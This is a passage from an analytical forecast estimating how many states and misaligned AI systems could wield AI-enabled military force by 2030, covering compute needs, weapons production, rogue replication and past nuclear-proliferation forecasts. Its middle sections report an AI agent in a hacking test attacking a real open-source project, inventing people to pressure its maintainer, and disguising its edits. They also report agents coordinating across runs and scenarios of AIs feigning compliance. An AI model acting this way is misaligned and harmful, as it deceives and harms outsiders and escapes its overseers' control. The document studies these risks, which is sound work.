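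States whose organisations train a capable model pass the fixed-level test in every case. In the central case, matching the first capable model by the end of 2030 takes the equivalent of about 58,000 Blackwell chips running for six months, and the state needs to keep less than 2 percent of that computing power to pass.

The near-leader requirement is a share of the world's computing power rather than a fixed amount, because the leader's stock will keep growing. In the low case, a state needs 7 percent, about a tenth of the current American share. Outside the United States, only China clearly has 7 percent now. The leader meets the requirement automatically, so the near-leader rows cover only other states. The last row for each version applies if the model's weights are public. All the percentages of states are rough judgments.

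| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the fixed level of harm | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| **Fixed level: states that trained the model** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |
| **Fixed level: states with a stolen or allied copy** | **50%** | **80%** | **95%** |
| **Fixed level: all states after an open release** | **15%** | **40%** | **70%** |
| Share of world computing power needed to be near the leader | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
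| **Near-leader: other states that trained the model** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |
| **Near-leader: states with a stolen or allied copy** | **5%** | **20%** | **50%** |
| **Near-leader: all other states after an open release** | **0.5%** | **3%** | **10%** |

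## Checking whether a holder can turn AI into military force

AI workers might design a new missile in a few weeks, but someone would still have to build it. This check is *m* in the sum over candidates. Some attacks need large factories and others need almost nothing beyond computers, so the share of holders that pass depends on which attacks the threshold includes.

Missiles take years to deliver even when the model is already in production. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the schedule for JASSM, an American air-launched cruise missile. The Pentagon is expected to sign the contract for the missiles in its 2027 budget around April 2027, six months into the fiscal year. The first missile should arrive 36 months later and the last 11 months after that, in about March 2031. If AI removed the six months of negotiation,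 the last missile would still not arrive until about September 2030.

### What has to be built

Small attack drones are the easiest of these weapons to mass-produce. *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (Stone, 2026) reports Ukrainian and American production figures from Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's drone-buying programme. In *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), President Zelensky gives a higher Ukrainian total of 10 million a year, probably because he includes other types of drone.

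The figures for Russia come from Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. They may be too high, because Ukraine has a reason to stress Russian strength when it asks its allies for help.

| Country | Weapon | Output |
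|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Small attack drones | 6 to 7 million in 2026 |
| Russia | Small attack drones | 7.3 million planned for 2026 |
| Russia | Long-range drones, including decoys | About 10,000 a month |
| Russia | Iskander-M ballistic missiles | Up to 65 a month |
| United States | Small attack drones | Just under 200,000 ordered in total by February 2027 |
| United States | Latest Patriot interceptors | About 650 a year |
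| United States | Tomahawk cruise missiles | Fewer than 200 a year |

By mid-2026, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems it had ordered under its drone initiative, according to the British defence think tank RUSI.

China doesn't publish its missile output, so analysts look for indirect signs. CNN's *‘A new arms race’* (2025) used satellite images and government notices to estimate that sites linked to missile production had added over two million square metres of floor space since early 2020. Militarnyi's *China Increases Production of Launchers for DF-26 Ballistic Missiles* cites the defence publisher Janes, which counted at least 72 launchers assembled at one plant in 2023 and 2024. These figures show that China is expanding, but not how many missiles it could make in a long war. Asia Times notes that production depends on a few complex, closely connected facilities.

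Defenders have a harder time keeping up than attackers. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, while a Patriot missile, which can do the same job, costs over $3 million, according to Just Security. Ukraine fired about 700 of the most advanced Patriots in four winter months, more than their manufacturer made in a year. Cheap interceptors help against slow drones but can't stop ballistic missiles.

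Most of the materials for drones pass through China. China accounts for about 90 percent of the world's sintered rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. China also refines roughly two-thirds of the world's lithium and over 70 percent of the graphite for batteries. Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnets, so seven million drones with four motors each need 140 to 420 tonnes. AI might design a motor that works without these magnets, but someone would have to build the plants to produce it.

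A state making these materials itself would also need a lot of electricity, because factories heat carbon fibre and synthetic graphite to well over 1,000°C. Those factories would compete for power with the data centres running the AI. An enemy can bomb power stations, which are much harder to hide than a drone workshop.

### Which attacks need factories?

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes weapons that are hard to make because people lack the expertise from those that are hard to make because of the physical work involved. A capable model can supply expertise but not a uranium enrichment plant, so free technical advice would still leave most of the cost of a nuclear weapon.

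| Route | What the attacker has to build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Almost nothing beyond its computers | The target's defences |
| Biological weapons | A laboratory | Expertise and practical skill |
| Mass autonomous drones | Thousands of long-range drones, or many more small ones | Factories and imported parts |
| Disarming a nuclear power | Missiles, interceptors, sensors and satellites on a huge scale | Industry and time |

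A holder needs almost no industrial capacity to carry out a cyber attack. It must know how the target's equipment works, and to keep the power off for a month it must damage machinery or break in again whenever engineers restore the supply. This work takes skill but no factory, and AI might be able to do all of it.

Biological weapons also largely bypass the filter. The essay's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had plenty of money but failed to make working biological weapons because its members didn't understand the organisms they were handling. The essay concludes that technical help would have made the cult far deadlier. That is plausible, but advice can't fully replace practice, and a model can't do the careful laboratory work itself, so more holders will probably fail on this route than on the cyber one.

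An attacker needs factories to build drones, but better AI reduces the number of drones it needs. According to the essay, Russian drones once disabled a third of Ukraine's power grid in a week, although only about 20 percent got through. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 hits to black out a country. If 20 percent of its drones get through, it must launch 10,000, but if AI navigation raised that share to 60 percent, about 3,300 would be enough. A state making 500 long-range drones a month would need 20 months to build 10,000 and under seven months to build 3,300.

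Disarming a nuclear power requires by far the most industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads for its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. An attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly all of those China could launch. Pimpale's plan needs 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop ten missiles. Existing American factories could make at most about 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year, and at that pace 100,000 would take 50 years. An orbital interceptor might be simpler to make than a Patriot, but the attacker would also need rockets to launch it and satellites to guide it.

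The fixed-level version of the example question accepts the first three routes, so a state with no drone factories can still qualify. Setting the threshold at winning a conventional war would exclude that state, and setting it at disarming a nuclear power would exclude nearly every actor.

### Which armed forces adopt new technology?

A state can have factories and still fail to use what they make. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the cost of a military innovation and the organisational change it requires predict how quickly it spreads and who benefits. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies this "adoption capacity theory" to AI.

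Cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has civilian uses. Railways spread fast because merchants wanted them, while stealth aircraft have no commercial market. Organisational change is greatest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main task or threatens its leaders, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

Aircraft carriers demanded a lot of both. Britain's navy invented them in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

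On this theory, AI that analyses drone footage should spread quickly, because it needs little new equipment and nobody important loses status. Drone swarms are cheap too, but they could make expensive aircraft and their pilots less important, so the richest air forces may be slow to adopt them. A disarming strike is costly and would require several branches of the armed forces to work together in ways they never have. Ranking states by military budget would therefore be a poor way to forecast which ones will adopt drone swarms, but a reasonable way to forecast which ones will be able to carry out a disarming strike.

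The theory is more informative about who will adopt AI than about when. Horowitz also concedes that explanations based on a force's openness to new ideas can become circular, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. He considers only narrow AI and expects armed forces to need more people who understand algorithms. More capable AI could do some of that work, which would make adoption easier than the theory implies.

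### Ukraine, Iran and the speed of adoption

The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, claims that a lead of a few months in AI models means little in war because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told it that most projects get stuck between a prototype and a system soldiers trust. The projects need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to equipment that predates AI. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that keeps working when an enemy cuts communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

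Ukraine is the best counterexample. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Cat Buchatskiy of the Ukrainian analysis group Snake Island says the country had only about 3,000 drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, nearly all imported fully assembled from China. Attack drones became common in the summer of 2023. Soldiers now take drones apart near the front and refit them for each mission, for example by changing the radio frequency to avoid jamming. By 2025 small attack drones accounted for over 60 percent of Russian losses, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, which is not a neutral source.

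Buchatskiy says Ukraine's largest makers of attack drones took two to three years to reach full production. Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet-powered drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Both countries were fighting a major war, and few states at peace would move as fast.

Ukraine is also better evidence for the rapid spread of drones than of AI. The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports that David Petraeus, a former CIA director, told CBS News he expects AI to be the next big change in how drones fight. Remote pilots now fly many drones by radio, and both sides jam the signals within about 20 miles of the front. AI is already in use in other ways. TechRadar's *US confirms it will leverage Ukraine's expertise in military drones* reports that Ukrainian combat software has supported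 over 100,000 missions since 2024, though that figure doesn't show how much AI contributed.

The 2026 war in Iran is stronger evidence that an established military can adopt AI software quickly. Claude was supporting operations there within about two years of American agencies first using it. This fits Horowitz's theory, because staff could use the model without changing what pilots and ships did.

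The same war showed how quickly a military can run out of missiles. JINSA (2026), an American think tank, estimates that the United States used about 1,100 long-range JASSMs (42 percent of its prewar stock) and 850 Tomahawks (27 percent). It also used about half of its most advanced Patriot interceptors. CSIS estimates that the United States used more than 1,000 Tomahawks and expects replacing them to take until late 2030. If AI had doubled the number of strikes each day, American forces would have used up the same missiles in half the time. Weisiger argues that combat destroys equipment so fast that resupply would limit even a military run by AGI.

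The claim that absorption takes years is therefore about right for new weapons but too pessimistic for software that helps existing staff. In the central case, a state could download a capable model in January 2030 if a Chinese developer published it immediately. Eleven months would be enough time to organise a cyber campaign but probably not to start a drone industry.

### Could AI build the factories?

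These delays assume that people do most of the work. If AI and robots did it instead, industry might expand much faster, and the non-state actor in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that builds an automated military from scratch would be easier to imagine. At first AI would direct human workers, so that people with little training could do skilled jobs. Robots would then take over more of the physical work, and eventually robot-run factories would produce the robots and machines for further factories. If it takes *T* years for industry to double in this way, then after *t* years:

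output = present output × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Output would quadruple in two years if it doubled every year, and grow 16-fold if it doubled every six months.

Ukraine's drone industry shows that one industry can double its output about once a year without advanced robots. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts output at 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. But Ukraine bought parts from China and hired people from other industries, including software engineers and staff from video game companies. The government also set aside about $18.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. An entire economy has no other industries to hire from. It would also have to expand its mines, refineries and power stations, and the slowest of these to expand would limit its growth.

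Rapid growth would favour states that already have large factories, because existing factories have to make the first robots. China looks especially well placed, since robots use many of the same motors, magnets and batteries as drones. Its largest drone maker, DJI, has 76 percent of the world market for small commercial drones, according to the Hoover Institution. The United States leads in AI but depends on Chinese parts. Metz thinks the "vast majority" of drones the Pentagon bought in an earlier phase of its programme probably had Chinese motors.

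Smaller states could gain a lot of military force from AI without catching up with larger rivals. Horowitz notes that rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, have the most reason to replace soldiers with machines. But a state with a twentieth of a rival's industrial output has to double its output more than four times to match the rival's present level. If it doubled every nine months while the rival doubled every year, catching up would take about 13 years. Passing a fixed threshold is much easier, because the state needs only enough drones to cause the specified harm, however many its rival has.

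Automated growth will probably come too late to change the 2030 count much. In the central case, the first capable model appears only two years before the count. Even if that model could direct robots well from the first day, people would have to build most of the early robot factories at close to today's speed. In the high case there are three years, which might be enough for a few more states to start mass-producing drones.

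### Illustrative values for 2030

The shares below are rough judgments and apply to states that already hold a capable model and can run it. The low case assumes strong defences and slow adoption. The high case assumes that AI helps new users overcome their lack of experience and that Chinese parts stay on sale.

A state needs only one workable route to cause the fixed level of harm, so the share of holders with at least one can't be lower than the share for cyber attack, which is 85 percent in the central case. If success on each route were independent, the share would be 94 percent. But states that are good at one route are often good at the others, so the central value is lower, at 90 percent.

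The near-leader version needs armed forces that can use AI across most military tasks. Few states have enough chips to reach this stage, and most of these states have large, well-equipped forces.

If 40 states held a capable model and could run it, then under the central values 34 could use it for a decisive cyber attack, 10 for a mass drone attack and none to disarm a nuclear power.

| Share of holders that pass | Low | Central | High |
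|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Biological weapons | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Mass autonomous drones | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Disarming a nuclear power | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| **Fixed level: at least one of the first three routes** | **65%** | **90%** | **97%** |
| **Near-leader: holders other than the leader** | **50%** | **80%** | **95%** |

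## Deciding when misaligned AI systems and their copies count as actors

Some forecasts include misaligned AI that escapes its developer, because it could use military force for its own ends or bargain with governments by threatening them. As far as public evidence shows, no such system exists. A forecaster still needs a rule for counting one, partly because an AI can run as a million copies, which would outnumber the world's states if each counted as an actor.

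### Conditions for counting an AI

An AI counts as a capable actor if it meets four conditions:

- It pursues aims of its own.
- Its operators can't stop it.
- It has secure computing power, or enough money to keep buying it.
- It can cause effects above the threshold.

The condition about aims separates an actor from a weapon. If an armed group orders a model to attack power stations and can call off the attack, the group is the actor. If the group loses control and the model pursues a different aim, the model may be an actor.

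The one-year test for states also works for deciding whether an AI is free from its operators. An AI passes if it could keep running for a year after its developer and the world's governments began trying to shut it down, so evading its monitors for a weekend is not enough.

Secure computing power is probably the hardest condition to meet. In the central case, an actor needs the equivalent of 1,000 of today's Blackwell chips to cause the fixed level of harm. At $2 per H100-hour, renting them for a year costs $42 million now, and would cost about $8.5 million at the end of 2030 if prices kept falling at the present rate. An AI might steal that much money, but a cloud company could cancel the contract if it discovered that the AI was its customer. The AI would have to hide behind false customers at several companies, or break into thousands of machines without anyone noticing. A government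 might shelter it, but if the government could switch off the chips, the AI would fail the one-year test.

### Rogue replication

An escaped AI might start small and grow. METR, an American research group that tests frontier models, studied this possibility in 2024 and called it "rogue replication". In this scenario, the AI copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, earns or steals money, and spends it on running more copies.

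The speed of growth depends on how much the copies earn compared with what they cost. Three chips can hold a model the size of Kimi K2.6, and renting them costs about $126,000 a year. If the AI earned twice its costs each year and spent everything on chips at constant prices, it would take more than eight years to grow from three chips to 1,000. If it earned ten times its costs, it would take two and a half years. The central case leaves two years between the first capable model and the count, so an AI starting from one copy would have to be extremely profitable. A single large theft of money or computing power would let it grow much faster.

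METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their operators' permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. A deployment doesn't count as an actor if the company can shut it down immediately after finding it. The assessment left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so it is less informative about an AI that gains influence slowly.

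### The Mythos 5 incident

The best public evidence on how AI agents behave outside their limits comes from an accident during a hacking test that AISI ran in July 2026. Seven models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times, 43 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The public can't use the models in that configuration.

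AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them, in nine runs, to Mythos 5. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

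Mythos 5 did not come close to being a capable actor. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge, so it was pursuing its operators' aim by means they had not allowed. It ran on AISI's machines and didn't try to break out of them. AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing suspicious traffic. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch it as it happened.

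AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately and still broke the rules.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for similar cases in about 481 million of its own transcripts. The search found four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems without permission, and no others as serious. All four happened in tests where a partner had told Claude it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Serious incidents therefore seem rare, though Anthropic used Claude to review the transcripts, and its first, smaller search had missed one of the four.

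### What happened in the replays

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for AISI whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood its situation. In the original run, it had described the people it was attacking as simulated. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

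Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Yet after about four edits, when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor justifications for its actions. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The errors always favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. This explanation makes hidden aims less of a concern, but it also means that an AI without them could do serious harm.

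The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six ranged from 0 to 8 percent. The newer Anthropic models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse when they don't recognise one. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

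When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. Better models will overcome more of those obstacles.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. It also warns that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

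In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

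Limited capability is a poor reason to expect low risk in 2030. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it still judged the risk of catastrophe low. In the central case, the first capable model arrives more than two years after those models.

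### How many actors are a million copies?

A million copies of an escaped model could count as one actor, a coalition or many separate actors. Which of these they are depends on whether they share aims, can communicate and can make commitments that bind one another, and on how far different training or memories have made them diverge.

Computing power limits the number of actors, whatever the answers to these questions. A copy that can't cause the specified harm with its own chips isn't a capable actor. A million workers using Kimi K2.6 need between 20,000 and 240,000 Blackwell chips, depending on context length. If each actor needs 1,000 chips, those chips could support at most 20 to 240 actors, even if no copy cooperates with any other.

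| AI systems | Result of the tests | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies in contact | Same aims, easy communication, little divergence | One |
| Separately tuned versions of one model | Easy communication, but aims may have diverged | One if the aims still match, otherwise one per version |
| Models from rival laboratories | Probably different aims, so they need binding agreements | One each, or one in total if they can act only together |
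| Identical copies cut off from each other | Same aims at first, but no way to agree on a plan | One per group with enough chips |

Allied governments count as separate actors if each can act alone. Some groups of identical AI copies could also act alone, but they count as one actor because they follow a common plan, as an army's divisions do even if each has the weapons to attack on its own. If a government cut the link between copies in Europe and copies in Asia, each group could start a war without the other, and they would count as two actors.

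Cutting copies off from one another may be difficult. During AISI's tests, agents were supposed to work independently, but one left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Because the agents had all been given the same task, their cooperation isn't evidence that copies share hidden aims.

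### Will copies cooperate?

Identical copies have a reason to cooperate if they share a goal for the state of the world, because one copy's success achieves that goal for all of them. But if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies compete for the same chips.

They might cooperate even then, because identical copies tend to make the same choices. Suppose two copies must each decide whether to share a stock of chips or grab it. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Grabbing pays more whatever the other copy does. But if there is a probability *q* that the other copy makes the same choice, then:

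expected benefit of sharing = 3*q*

expected benefit of grabbing = *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Sharing is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. A copy that regarded the other's choice as already settled would grab the chips no matter how similar the two were.

The argument also weakens as copies diverge, which starts as soon as they have different work to do. Mythos 5 had the same weights in all 43 of AISI's runs, but it broke the rules in only nine. In the replays, the same model condemned an attack when answering questions and carried it out when working on the task. So copies with identical weights won't necessarily make the same decisions in different situations. A developer could exploit this by using some copies to watch others.

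### Scenarios with one AI or several

*AI 2027* imagines the copies of a misaligned AI as a single collective. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a misaligned model that pretends to comply. As OpenBrain's staff lose the ability to contribute to AI research, Agent-4 takes over the design of its successor, Agent-5, and builds it around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, meaning all the copies together.

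*AI 2027 Response* questions whether Agent-4 could trust Agent-5, its more capable successor. OpenBrain's staff had failed to give Agent-4 the aims they intended, and Agent-4 might fail in the same way with Agent-5. The two models would then be rivals, and would count as separate actors if each held enough chips.

Separate AI actors could also come from different companies. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. If all three companies' AIs were misaligned and escaped, there could be three AI actors.

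Rival AIs might then make a treaty. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes one enforced by another superintelligence, Consensus-1. The treaty would limit one AI to 25 percent of the resources in space and another to 50 percent. Consensus-1 would be the only capable actor among them if it could stop any signatory from breaking the treaty, but a signatory that could break it and survive would also count.

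### Avoiding double counting

An AI that secretly steers a laboratory or state can be counted twice, once as itself and once as the institution it steers. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain and the American government still seem to be in charge while Agent-4 is working inside the company. A forecaster who listed both the United States and Agent-4 might be counting one actor as two.

A misaligned AI system counts as an actor if it would win a disagreement with the company and government overseeing it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, so Agent-4 was not yet an actor. If the company and the government had both tried and failed to shut it down, Agent-4 would have been the actor and the United States would no longer have counted separately.

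Suppose there are five capable states before anyone considers AI:

| Situation | Count |
|---|---|
| An AI influences one state, which could still shut it down | 5 |
| An AI controls one state's decisions | 5 |
| The same AI controls three states' decisions | 3 |
| An AI holds its own chips, outside any state's control | 6 |

Misaligned AI can lower the number of actors as well as raise it. The number would fall if several governments relied on copies of the same model and those copies worked together against those governments.

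### Illustrative values for 2030

The values below cover only AI systems outside any state's control, because an AI that had captured a single state would not change the count. Each chance assumes the AI has met the conditions above it in the table. The chances of causing the fixed level of harm are the same as for states.

The other inputs are rough judgments. In the central case, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one capable model has dangerous aims of its own. AISI's tests show that training doesn't reliably keep models within their limits, but a model with lasting aims of its own would be a more serious failure than anything AISI saw. In the high case, rival laboratories lose control of three models.

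An AI outside state control is very unlikely to meet the near-leader threshold, because in the central case it would need 1 percent of the world's computing power. At the end of 2025, that was about 160,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $2.8 billion a year to rent.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model above the threshold | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| A capable model has dangerous aims of its own | 10% | 40% | 60% |
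| Its operators can't stop it | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| It has secure computing power or money | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It can cause the fixed level of harm | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| **Chance of no AI actor at the end of 2030** | **99.8%** | **95%** | **76%** |
| Average number of AI actors, if there are any | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Fixed level: expected number of AI actors** | **0.002** | **0.08** | **0.7** |
| **Near-leader: expected number of AI actors** | **0** | **0** | **0.05** |

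## Checking the estimate against past forecasts of weapons spread

An estimate built from many inputs can be badly wrong even if each input looks reasonable. If a forecaster overestimates each of the four probabilities in the sum over candidates by 20 percent, the expected count is about twice as high as it should be. Comparing the estimate with how earlier technologies spread can expose this kind of error, because the historical record doesn't depend on those inputs.

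### Kennedy's warning and the intelligence estimates

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, defended his efforts to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. He said he feared that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

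*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, for a total of 12, and that many others could follow as costs fell. He also rated how motivated 18 countries without nuclear weapons were to get them. Only China, Israel and Egypt rated above "moderate", and China and Israel went on to build weapons. Of the other 15, only India did.

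Three months after Kennedy spoke, however, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. American intelligence analysts thought eight more countries had the resources to build nuclear weapons, but that only China had started and only Israel was likely to follow.

| Country | Estimated time to a first test | What happened |
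|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years after deciding | Never built a weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 years after deciding | Probably had a usable weapon by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years after deciding | Never built a weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 years after deciding | Never built a weapon |
| India | 4–5 years after deciding | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy and Japan | 5–6 years after deciding | Never built a weapon |
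| China | Possibly 1964 | Tested a device in October 1964 |

By 1975 there were seven nuclear states, counting India. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them.

Other forecasts were less accurate than the 1963 estimate. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), analysts in 1957 gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb. In a 1975 study, CIA analysts saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation". *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveys six decades of forecasts and finds they were usually too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts. Early forecasters paid too much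 attention to technology and too little to intent. But forecasters also missed some programmes, and five days before the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, American intelligence still thought 1953 the most likely date.

Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy improved greatly in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from earlier mistakes. The 80 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because most countries never tried to build a bomb. A prediction that none of McNamara's 18 countries would ever build one would have been right about 15 of them, or 83 percent.

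### Why so few countries built the bomb

Cost explains little about the eight countries most able to build nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, which all eight could afford. Cost mattered more to governments that wanted a force large enough to deter the Soviet Union. France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, including civilian work, and the CIA's analysts expected such sums to discourage most other European countries.

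Countries' lack of desire for the bomb explains more. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most countries have seen nuclear weapons as a waste of money and scientific talent. In 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the CIA described Canada as abstaining by choice and Japan as deeply reluctant. According to Lavoy, American intelligence concluded in 1985 that developing countries' incentives to build the bomb had been weaker than analysts once thought.

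Governments' desire for nuclear weapons also depended on what other countries did. The CIA expected West German interest to grow if Germans began to doubt that the United States would defend them with nuclear weapons, so the American guarantee probably helped keep that interest low. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were not building them either. It did less to restrain the most determined states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

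Outside pressure probably mattered most in later cases. According to a Brown University profile, the political scientist Nicholas Miller considers American policy after 1980 a great success in restraining proliferation. In separate research, he finds that a civilian nuclear energy programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. But pressure can't explain why Canada or Italy abstained, since neither had a weapons programme to give up.

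### Did the warning prevent what it predicted?

Kennedy's forecast is hard to score because he predicted what would happen if efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons failed, and his government's efforts then partly succeeded. His government signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere in August 1963. It also proposed a shared nuclear force for NATO, which was never created, and considered a joint strike with the Soviet Union on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviets refused.

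The CIA's list puts a rough limit on how much these policies could have achieved. If all eight countries on it had built weapons, there would have been 12 nuclear states, three fewer than Kennedy's lowest figure for 1975. The actual total was seven, eight fewer than his figure. So even if policy alone stopped Canada, Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan, it explains only five of the eight missing states. The other three would have had to be countries that the analysts thought could not build weapons without outside help.

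The CIA also expected limited spread before the test ban, which suggests that Kennedy's warning was too pessimistic even without new policies. However, the agency's analysts probably assumed that American guarantees to allies would continue. AI forecasts depend on policy too. If a prediction that dozens of states will download a dangerous model persuades Beijing to stop the model's release, the prediction will look wrong even though it was useful. A forecaster can avoid this by giving one count with expected policies and another without them.

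### Encryption, where control collapsed

Governments lost control of strong encryption after 1975, although the previous 30 years of history would have supported a forecast that they would keep it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a practical method, RSA, in 1977. British government mathematicians had already found the same ideas but kept them secret.

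Personal computers were too slow to run RSA comfortably until around 1990, and the company selling it nearly went bankrupt in the meantime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government abandoned most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. The cost of hardware therefore limited the use of RSA for about 14 years after the method became public, and most export controls ended within a decade of hardware becoming cheap.

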